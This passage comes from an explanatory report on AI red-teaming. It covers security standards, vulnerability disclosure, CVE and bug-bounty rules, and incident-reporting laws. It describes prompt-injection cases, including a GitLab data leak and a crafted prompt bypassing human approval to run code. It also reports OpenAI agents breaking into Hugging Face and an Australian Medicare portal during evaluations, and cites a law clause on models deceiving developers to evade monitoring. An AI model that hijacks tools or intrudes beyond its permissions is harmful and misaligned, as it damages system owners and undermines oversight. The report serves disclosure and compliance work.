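Certificates normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. Auditors interview staff and examine a sample of records but do not attack the model themselves. The standard lets the organisation choose its testers.

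### CSA's AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes the AI Controls Matrix, now in version 1.1. The first release, in July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. CSA built it on its older Cloud Controls Matrix, which already called for periodic penetration tests by independent third parties, and added a domain on model security. The AI Controls Matrix is closer to a list of safeguards than ISO/IEC 42001 is, so a red-team finding is easier to match to a specific control objective.

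The matrix also assigns controls to the companies behind a product, such as the cloud provider, the model's provider and the company that builds the application. In the staff rota example, the hotel chain controls which pages the assistant can open, while the model's provider controls how well the model resists a guest's instructions. An assessor who holds the hotel chain responsible for both will ask it for evidence it can't produce.

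CSA runs a public registry called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), where companies publish assessments. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls, while the second level involves an outside assessor. In a self-assessment, a "yes" to a question about penetration testing is the company's own claim, so a buyer who relies on it should ask for the test report. An assessor would normally want the scope of the test, the testers' independence, the findings and proof that somebody followed them up.

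### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, makes the most direct use of red-team results. A certificate lasts a year, and its holder must have the agent tested at least every three months. The standard requires third-party tests of resistance to adversarial input such as prompt injection. Other tests cover harmful output, invented facts and unsafe tool calls, so findings that involve no attacker can also serve as evidence.

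The assessor reviews technical test results as well as the company's policies and operating records. The hotel would need a policy that limits the assistant to public pages, and an outside tester would have to try to make the assistant open an internal page.

Quarterly outside tests improve on "a regular cadence", but an agent can change several times in three months, so a January test may not apply to the February model, even if the agent is certified. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents and benefits if the standard becomes popular. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want honest tests, but it also wants customers to pass them. Buyers should ask who chose the testers and whether the attacks were new to the company that built the agent. In CAISI's tests, better attacks raised the success rate against the same model from 11 to 81 per cent, which shows how much the second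 question matters.

AIUC-1 has a link to CSA's STAR registry, so a buyer may come across both there. A registry entry can direct the buyer to an assessment but adds no testing, so the buyer still has to check whether that assessment was a questionnaire, an audit of procedures or an attack on the product. The entry's date also matters because AIUC revises its standard every quarter.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI EN 304 223

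ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on security threats to AI systems, such as data poisoning and model theft. It became a Draft International Standard in 2025, and anyone who cites it should say whether they used the draft or a later text. Because it sets no requirements, an auditor can't certify an organisation against it. It is more useful before a test than after one, because a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can use it to decide which threats its red team should cover. An auditor can then ask why the team left any out.

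ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued it as a European Standard in December 2025, based on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to end of life. Adoption is voluntary, but anyone who claims to conform must meet the provisions that use "shall", of which there are many.

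One principle requires developers to test what they release as part of a security assessment, and system operators to test before they deploy. The standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills but does not require them. It also recommends that developers share their test results with operators. The hotel could then concentrate on its own tools and data instead of repeating attacks that the model's provider has already tried. Major updates call for a new round of testing, so the interval between tests depends on how often the system changes.

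An assessor would expect the hotel to have dated test results from before deployment and new results after each major update. A provider may consider a new model version minor because the interface is the same, even though it behaves differently under attack. The hotel can avoid disputes over what counts as major by deciding in advance to retest after any change to the model, the system prompt or the tools.

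### The standards side by side

| Document | Status and force | Adversarial testing | How often | By whom | Evidence an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 and AI 600-1 | Published, voluntary; AI RMF under revision | Suggested by name in AI 600-1 | "Regular", with no interval | People who did not develop the same model | Test reports, testers' instructions, decisions on each risk |
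| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft | A source of improvements | No interval | The organisation, with its suppliers | Recorded vulnerabilities and changes made after tests |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | In development | Penetration testing is in the underlying catalogue | Organisation sets it, unless an overlay does | Depends on the controls selected | Results of control assessments |
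| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, certifiable | Not required by name | Planned intervals and significant changes | Organisation chooses | Its own test procedure and proof that it followed it |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Published, voluntary | Penetration tests and model security | Periodic | Independent third parties for penetration tests | Questionnaire answers, test reports, follow-up |
| AIUC-1 | Published, certifiable | Required | At least every three months | Third parties | Test results, policies and operating records |
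| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance; draft in 2025 | Helps to choose threats | No audit cycle | Organisation chooses | None of its own |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Security testing required for conformity | Before release or deployment, and after major updates | Independent testers recommended | Dated results for each version |

One well-documented red-team test can support several rows, as long as the company checks each requirement instead of assuming that a published crosswalk is correct. The strictest row should set the schedule and the choice of testers. For a company that wants both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and AIUC-1, this means outside tests every three months, with extra tests after significant changes.

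### What an auditor can infer from a finding

One successful attack can prove that a control failed. For example, if a hotel's rule is that its assistant opens only public pages, showing a guest a single staff rota proves that the rule failed. The auditor needs to confirm that the rule was active in the version tested and that the testers hadn't switched it off to make the test easier. AISI disabled the cyber classifiers in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, so those results can't show that the classifiers failed.

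Some controls come with a weaker claim. Suppose the hotel claims only that a filter stops at least 95 per cent of attacks of this kind. One success is consistent with that claim, but 14 in 20 attempts are not, because the chance of so many would be far below one in a billion if only 5 per cent of attacks got through. The auditor therefore has to check what the organisation claims for the control before counting successes.

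A failed control also doesn't prove that the management system failed. The hotel may have known about the weakness, accepted the risk for good reasons and set a review date. The auditor has a stronger case that the system failed if the same finding appears in three successive reports and nobody has taken charge of it. The evidence for this is the record of what happened after the tests, and another successful attack would add little.

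### What a clean test leaves open

A test without a successful attack shows only that these testers, with these attacks and this much time, did not get through the version they tested. AI 600-1 warns in MS-2.5-001 against extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". Its appendix adds that jailbreak tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable.

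The value of a clean result depends heavily on how good the testers are. Suppose an auditor initially sees an even chance that the assistant has a serious flaw. If the testers would find such a flaw 90 per cent of the time, a clean test lowers that chance to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. If they would find it only 20 per cent of the time, a clean test lowers the chance only to 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44 per cent. A company can roughly estimate a team's detection rate by planting known flaws in a copy of the product and counting how many the team finds.

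A clean test may also provide no evidence about the control the auditor cares about. If the model refused all 20 requests for the staff page, the assistant never tried to open it, so the limit on the page-opening tool had nothing to block. If the logs show that this happened, the limit still needs a direct test.

The scope of the test also matters. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks the interactions between models, users and their surroundings. A clean report on the model alone is poor evidence for the hotel's product, because the worst finding there came from a tool the hotel had added. An auditor should compare the components listed in the report with those in the product and treat any that are missing from the report as untested.

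An auditor's own work has a similar limit. Suppose the hotel has closed 40 findings, and four of them were never retested. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 30 per cent chance of missing all four. A clean sample therefore doesn't prove that every fix was tested, and the auditor can do better by checking every high-severity finding and sampling only the rest.

A clean report is still complete evidence that the hotel carried out the quarterly test it promised. As evidence of security, it shows only that a particular version of the assistant withstood a particular set of attacks at the time of the test. An auditor who concludes from it that "the assistant resists prompt injection" has gone beyond the evidence, even if the certificate is valid.

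## How is a flaw reported to the people who can fix it?

The hotel chain can't retrain the model behind its booking assistant, so it has to tell the model's provider about the flaw, preferably before criminals hear of it. Security researchers do this through coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to the people who can fix it before anyone makes it public.

### From report to publication

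Two international standards describe the process for software in general. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) gives vendors guidelines for receiving reports from outsiders and publishing information about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers the vendor's internal work between those two steps, with requirements and recommendations for investigating and repairing a reported flaw.

OpenAI (2025) describes its own version of the process in its policy on CVE identifiers:

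1. **Report.** A researcher sends OpenAI a description of the flaw.
2. **Acknowledgement.** OpenAI aims to confirm receipt within three business days.
3. **Triage.** Its security team checks that the flaw is real and judges its impact and severity. It may ask the researcher for more information.
4. **Fix.** OpenAI works on a repair. It asks the researcher to keep the details private and treats the report as confidential, though it may share it with "relevant partners".
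5. **Publication.** Once a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place, OpenAI and the researcher agree on a timeline for disclosure. OpenAI credits the researcher on request.

The policy has no deadline for the fix, which matters more for a model than for ordinary software.

Triage is under particular strain. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, held a forum in July 2026 on flaws that people find with AI tools. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings. Stig Palmquist, a panellist, wanted reports to contain only the detail needed to understand and reproduce the problem, because long AI-written submissions make real flaws harder to assess. For the staff rota, a transcript, the product version and the success count (14 of 20 attempts) would be more useful than several pages of explanation.

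Some reports never reach triage. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no disclosure channel and only 18 per cent explicitly addressed AI security.

Both ISO standards are being revised. The current editions address vendors, but the draft scope of the new ISO/IEC 29147 refers to anyone who practises vulnerability disclosure, and the draft scope of the new ISO/IEC 30111 refers to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities. The wider wording would suit a company like the hotel chain, which supplies the assistant but is itself a customer of the company that supplies the model.

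### Who may assign a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier gives a vulnerability one public name, so that customers can look up whether their version has it. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign one. CNAs are often software suppliers, but they also include researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. The CVE Program sets out their duties in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The rules described here are from version 4.0, and anyone citing a rule in a dispute should check it against version 4.2.0 (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026.

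The CNA whose scope best fits the product, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root has to decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private, the researcher has to go through a dispute process instead. Only researchers who have published can therefore get a quick second opinion, which gives them a reason to publish early even though the system depends on people keeping flaws private for a while.

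AI companies may soon assign more identifiers for other companies' products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial for developers whose models find many vulnerabilities. A human has to validate each finding, and the developer has to contact the supplier. The developer can assign an identifier only if the supplier is not itself a CNA and no other CNA has assigned one after 72 hours. The pilot deals with flaws that AI finds, which are mostly ordinary software bugs, and does not change how the programme treats flaws in AI.

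### Applications, models and hosted services

Under version 4.0, a CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. It should also assign one whether or not a fix exists, so it shouldn't reject a prompt injection flaw because nobody can fix it. However, the flaw must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Getting past a detector normally counts only if the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so.

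Flaws in applications meet these conditions most easily. CVE-2024-3303 is a prompt injection flaw in GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. Developers use GitLab to store code and discuss problems with it in issues. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions, starting with 16.0, and credits a researcher who reported the flaw through a bug bounty. The identifier was useful because data had leaked across an access boundary and customers who ran their own copy had to upgrade. A 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a similar case in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. A crafted prompt could bypass human approval and run Python code on the agent's host. Users could fix the flaw by installing version 0.8.5.

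OpenAI is the CNA for its own products, and its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. In line with the rule on security impact, the policy covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, software or data, which a scam message does not. OpenAI asks people to report model behaviour through other channels.

OpenAI's treatment of hosted services is harder to reconcile with the rules. The company generally does not reserve identifiers for server-side flaws, presumably because users have nothing to install. But the CVE Program has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, and EchoLeak received an identifier although Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. The same kind of prompt injection could therefore get a public record at one company but not at another, and a buyer who compares vendors by counting their CVEs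 would penalise the more open one. If a flaw is already public, the researcher who found it can still take it to the Root, because a CNA's advance notice that it won't assign an identifier counts as a refusal under the rules.

Whether a model itself can have a vulnerability is more controversial. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it almost never can. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. It also argues that a CVE for a weakness common to all models doesn't help the user of one of them. It makes an exception for a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned, because the backdoor is in a particular file that users can identify and replace.

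The CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view from its AI working group, which said that most issues arise in applications. The group was drafting a playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, the group suggests separating prompt injections that only evade a detector from those that lead to a familiar weakness, such as exposed personal data.

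NVIDIA's argument works for most cases but relies on a narrow definition of a vulnerability, which requires a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program's definition also includes conditions that let someone violate a security policy. Models also differ more than NVIDIA allows for. In CAISI's public contest, the number of successful hijackings varied sharply between models, and a buyer would want to know that. But the buyer would learn more from a success rate than from an identifier, so this variation is a better argument for publishing test results than for assigning CVEs to models.

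Another rule in version 4.0 may decide some of these cases. If a product is vulnerable because of another product it uses, the CNA has to determine whether there was a secure way to use that other product. Each vulnerable application gets its own identifier if there was, and all of them share one if there wasn't. The hotel could have used the same model safely by restricting the page-opening tool, so the flaw belongs to its assistant. A support agent whose job is to follow strangers' instructions may have no secure way to use the model. In that case, the rule favours a single identifier for the underlying problem, which is close to what NVIDIA wants to avoid.

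### Several owners, many vendors and no patch

GitLab could fix its flaw by releasing a new version, but the staff rota case involves the hotel, the model's provider and perhaps a company that supplied the page-opening tool, and each can say that another should act. BSI's *Cybersecurity multi party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling*, a guide to applying the two ISO standards when several companies are involved, includes a role for coordinators who are not vendors. Even with a coordinator, the red team should send each party the details of the part it can change. The provider needs the prompt and the number of times the model followed it, and the tool's supplier needs to know that the tool opens internal addresses. The names on the rota can be left out of both reports because neither company needs them.

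An attack may also work on models from many developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The person who discovers such an attack therefore has to contact every developer, often through very different forms. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, has 7 fields, while MITRE ATLAS's has 53. If the researcher reports to only the first developer, the other developers' users remain exposed.

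Often a flaw can't be patched outright, and developers can only use training and filters to make the attack less likely to work. Users of hosted models may not see which version they are using, and an attack may stop working after an unannounced change. Testers should therefore save the full transcript and the date before they report a flaw, or they may be unable to prove it existed.

### One report for everyone affected

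*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared channels for reporting flaws to all affected developers. FLARE-AI is a reporting tool that puts much of this into practice. Its definition of a "flaw" includes anything that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so both a data leak and a jailbreak that produces scam messages qualify.

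The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

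The tool then produces a file that other software can read. The reporter can just download it, or send it to developers, coordinators and incident databases they choose. When the reporter names a model, the tool suggests who else should know. It doesn't store reports centrally by default, which is sensible because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and watched security researchers use prototypes of FLARE-AI to report real flaws. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. It was available as a demonstration in mid-2026, and several organisations had committed to receive its reports. Easy distribution could make triage worse, since a weak report sent to ten developers wastes time at all of them.

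Some shared reporting channels exist. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University accepts reports about any company's product, lets reporters stay anonymous and coordinates between vendors. It handles vulnerabilities, so it is better suited to reports about a tool that opens internal pages than to reports about a model that writes scams. The AI Incident Database accepts a wider range of problems, but an entry there doesn't oblige anyone to fix them. CISA has published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

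0DIN, a bounty programme backed by Mozilla, also covers models from different developers. It pays $500 for a simple refusal bypass and up to $15,000 for the most serious findings, according to *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*, an entry in CyberSecTools' product directory. 0DIN sells companies test prompts and other products made from these findings, so it has a commercial reason to collect attacks that the developers won't pay for.

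### What the large developers accept

OpenAI has two public bounty programmes. The older one covers security vulnerabilities and had rewarded 409 of them since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The newer one, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March, covers abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The most exceptional critical findings can now earn $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

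The details for Google and Anthropic in the table come from Longpre and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's terms from 2024 for its safety bounty.

| Programme | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Accepted if it gives access beyond the user's permissions | Not accepted |
| OpenAI, safety | Accepted if outside text hijacks an agent or leaks a user's data at least half the time | Not accepted, apart from private campaigns on particular harms |
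| Google | Three of its four categories of prompt attack are in scope | Content violations go to a separate channel |
| Anthropic | Takes vulnerability reports through the platform HackerOne | Invitation-only bounty for model safety |
| 0DIN | Accepted, for any developer's model | Accepted |

The programmes mostly cover the same kinds of flaws as the CVE rules. They give priority to injections that affect a user over text that a model should have refused to write. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks that don't qualify, such as those that produce rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI takes jailbreaks more seriously when the model's refusal would have withheld something dangerous, as its private campaigns on topics such as biological risks show.

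OpenAI requires that an agent hijacking work at least half the time, which saves its staff from investigating chance successes. But this also excludes an attack that works on 2 per cent of attempts, no matter how many times an attacker can try. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so a short test could have put it above or below the threshold by chance. A researcher with an unreliable attack should still report the number of attempts and try to find out why some succeed and others fail.

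Reports to the safety programme must also include clear steps for fixing the problem, because OpenAI says it can't reward requests for general product improvements. This is reasonable for a company that pays per bug, but the flaws that are hardest to patch are the least likely to earn a reward, so researchers have less reason to look for them.

### Legal protection for testers

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow a programme's rules. Without one, a tester who breaks a chatbot's terms of use to prove a flaw may lose their account or face a lawsuit. In a 2024 copy of its terms on Bugcrowd, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, but it did not accept reports of model-behaviour flaws through that platform and usually did not pay for them. A programme may therefore protect research that it does not pay for, so researchers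 have reason to check both.

A company can offer safe harbour only on its own behalf. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) notes that researchers who test risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, must also follow the tool providers' terms. A tester who attacks an agent that uses three outside services may therefore need permission from four companies. Companies also can't waive criminal law, so a safe harbour doesn't protect a tester who generates illegal images as evidence.

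### Should researchers publish working attack prompts?

OpenAI asks people who report a flaw to keep it private until it is fixed or sufficiently mitigated, which could mean indefinitely if no fix exists. Some researchers therefore set a time limit. The non-profit evaluator Transluce generally gives developers 60 days' notice before publishing a security vulnerability, under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated in August 2026). It will wait longer by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the vulnerability. For behavioural flaws, such as flattery or manipulation of users, Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice. When a developer can't fix such a flaw soon, telling the public may help people choose a safer product.

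Transluce puts universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in the security group. Its definition of that group requires a specific, feasible fix, but few universal jailbreaks have one. Transluce seems to include them because of the harm they could do, which is probably a better test than whether they have such a fix.

People who favour publishing the prompt itself argue that others can then check the claim and that the developer can't dismiss it. Developers who weren't contacted can also test their own models, which matters while companies don't share reports. Publication also puts pressure on vendors. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure greatly sped up software patches. But vendors were able to patch that software, and pressure achieves less when nobody knows how to fix the flaw.

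The main objection to publishing an attack prompt is that almost anyone can paste it into a chatbot, while many software exploits require skill to use. If the prompt works on a model whose weights are public, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Publication can also spoil later tests, because a developer may train the model to refuse that exact wording. Transluce may withhold some attack strings for this reason.

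Most of the benefits of publishing a flaw don't require the full prompt. A researcher can publish the type of attack, the affected versions, the success rate and the dates developers were notified. They can send the working prompt to those developers and to an independent tester who confirms the result. Withholding the prompt from the public is worthwhile when it unlocks help with weapons or hacking, but pointless when it is already circulating on social media or anyone could find it in an afternoon.

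Deciding whether to publish the prompt is easier for the hotel, because the prompt can no longer reveal the rota once engineers have restricted the page-opening tool. Other companies could then use the prompt to check their own assistants. The hotel should warn the tool's supplier before publishing, because the supplier's other customers may still have the same gap.

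## When must a regulator be told, and does a test result count?

A company that finds a flaw can usually decide whether to warn a supplier, but some laws require it to tell a public authority. They nearly always require a report only after an event, such as an injury or a break-in, so companies rarely have to report a red-team finding that harmed nobody. The same laws often also require companies to test their systems and keep records of the tests. A company that does not have to report a finding may therefore still have to test for the flaw and show a regulator the record on request.

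### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. The hotel chain is not one of these companies, but its model provider may be.

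Article 55 has applied to these companies since 2 August 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The text, which activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces, contains all three kinds of duty:

- to test the model, including by adversarial testing, in order to identify and reduce systemic risks
- to document that testing, and to keep track of serious incidents
- to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate

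The company must also protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A red-team report is evidence that the company has tested the model, and it may reveal a gap in the protection. But the duty to report applies only to a serious incident, which the Act defines as an event that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A successful attack in a closed test environment causes none of these.

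The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" allows, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply, sets deadlines. Companies that sign its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise an initial report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, so it can't wait until it has finished investigating. It can note missing facts, leave the root-cause analysis for later and send updates at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

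Red-team findings can reach the AI Office by other routes. Companies that sign the Code send the Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and hand them over on request. If a serious incident happens, the root-cause analysis must cover any safeguard that failed. The company must also include related patterns, such as data on near misses, so it would be hard to leave out an earlier red-team finding that predicted the incident.

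### Is a break-in a serious incident?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI notified the AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all.

The uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the Act and the Code. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches. The Code's glossary also gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could therefore argue that the deadline applies only if a breach also causes one of the harms in the Act's definition. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions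 the Code leaves unanswered.

But on this narrow reading, the five-day deadline would have little purpose, because deaths, disrupted infrastructure and the other harms already have their own deadlines. The Code also includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The broad reading fits the Code better, though a court would start from the Act.

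Reporting is safer for a company that has signed the Code, which states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice, and OpenAI's case shows that a company can report an incident and still face an investigation. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, which should clarify what a sufficient report contains.

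### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The hotel's booking assistant is unlikely to qualify, but a recruitment tool that scores CVs probably does.

An amending law has postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duty to report incidents depends on the same classification, so in practice it will not apply until those dates either.

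Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but it covers outsiders' attempts to change a system's output by exploiting its vulnerabilities, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in a CV. The provider must include dated and signed test reports in the technical documentation, so a red-team finding belongs there even if nobody reports it to a regulator.

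Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. If testers get the recruitment tool to recommend a fictional applicant, no serious incident has occurred. The provider would have a serious incident to report if the flaw had led an employer to reject real applicants in breach of discrimination law.

Article 20 comes closest to making a test result reportable by itself. A provider who learns that a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. This applies even if the provider learns of the risk from a red team and nobody has been harmed. Most findings will be too minor to report, and the provider can fix a flaw in an unreleased product without telling anyone. But if testers show that a medical device already in use can be made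 to give dangerous advice, the provider may have to report it under Article 20 even if Article 73 doesn't require a report.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and connected hardware on the EU market, with or without AI. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Most of its other requirements, including regular security tests, start on 11 December 2027.

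A manufacturer must report when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or when a severe incident affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

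A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A red team working for the owner is not a malicious actor, however often its attack succeeds. The two Chrome zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found in OpenAI's test would not by themselves require Google to notify anyone under this rule. If Google learned that criminals were using one of them, it would have 24 hours to report it.

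A finding can still uncover something reportable. If the hotel searches its logs after the test and discovers that a guest obtained the staff rota in May, it may then have to report a personal data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, normally within 72 hours. A software manufacturer that finds traces of an earlier attack may have to report it under the CRA. Teams should therefore search the logs as soon as they confirm a finding, and record when they did.

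### State laws in the United States

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out of their test environments, as Fischer and Presta point out, so the duties come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which covers:

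- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a category for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

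Deception of this kind can be reportable even if it harms no one, so a test could reveal a reportable case. But the law excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The developer has no incident to report if a red team sets out to make a model secretly disable its monitoring and succeeds, but may have to tell the state within 15 days if the model does this during a routine coding test.

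The threshold for reporting is high. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable interval. A worrying red-team result could appear in such a summary even if it isn't an incident.

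New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, so the states will receive the same few reports sooner. Illinois also requires independent audits, so an auditor could compare how a developer handled a finding that never triggered a report with what the developer had promised to do.

### The deadlines together

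| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does a harmless test finding count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
| Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | Serious incident, by type | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As for Article 55 | No |
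| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Market surveillance authority | No, but Article 20 may require notice of a risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA | No |
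| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Only deception that the test was not designed to elicit |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Essentially as in California |
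| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | Essentially as in California |

All of these periods start when the company learns of the event or has enough evidence to suspect one, not when the event happens.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find information about public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament.

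The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

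OpenAI's security team found the break-in during a review of past runs and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

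News reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, put the delay at 84 days. That figure counts from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the e-mail. In Australian time the agent got in early on 19 June, so the delay was 83 days. A day makes little difference here, but it would matter a lot to a company with a 24-hour deadline, so records need times and time zones.

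Of those 83 days, 54 passed before 12 August and 29 after. Each deadline in the table is counted from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have become aware.

| Rule | Report due by | Days before the actual e-mail | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
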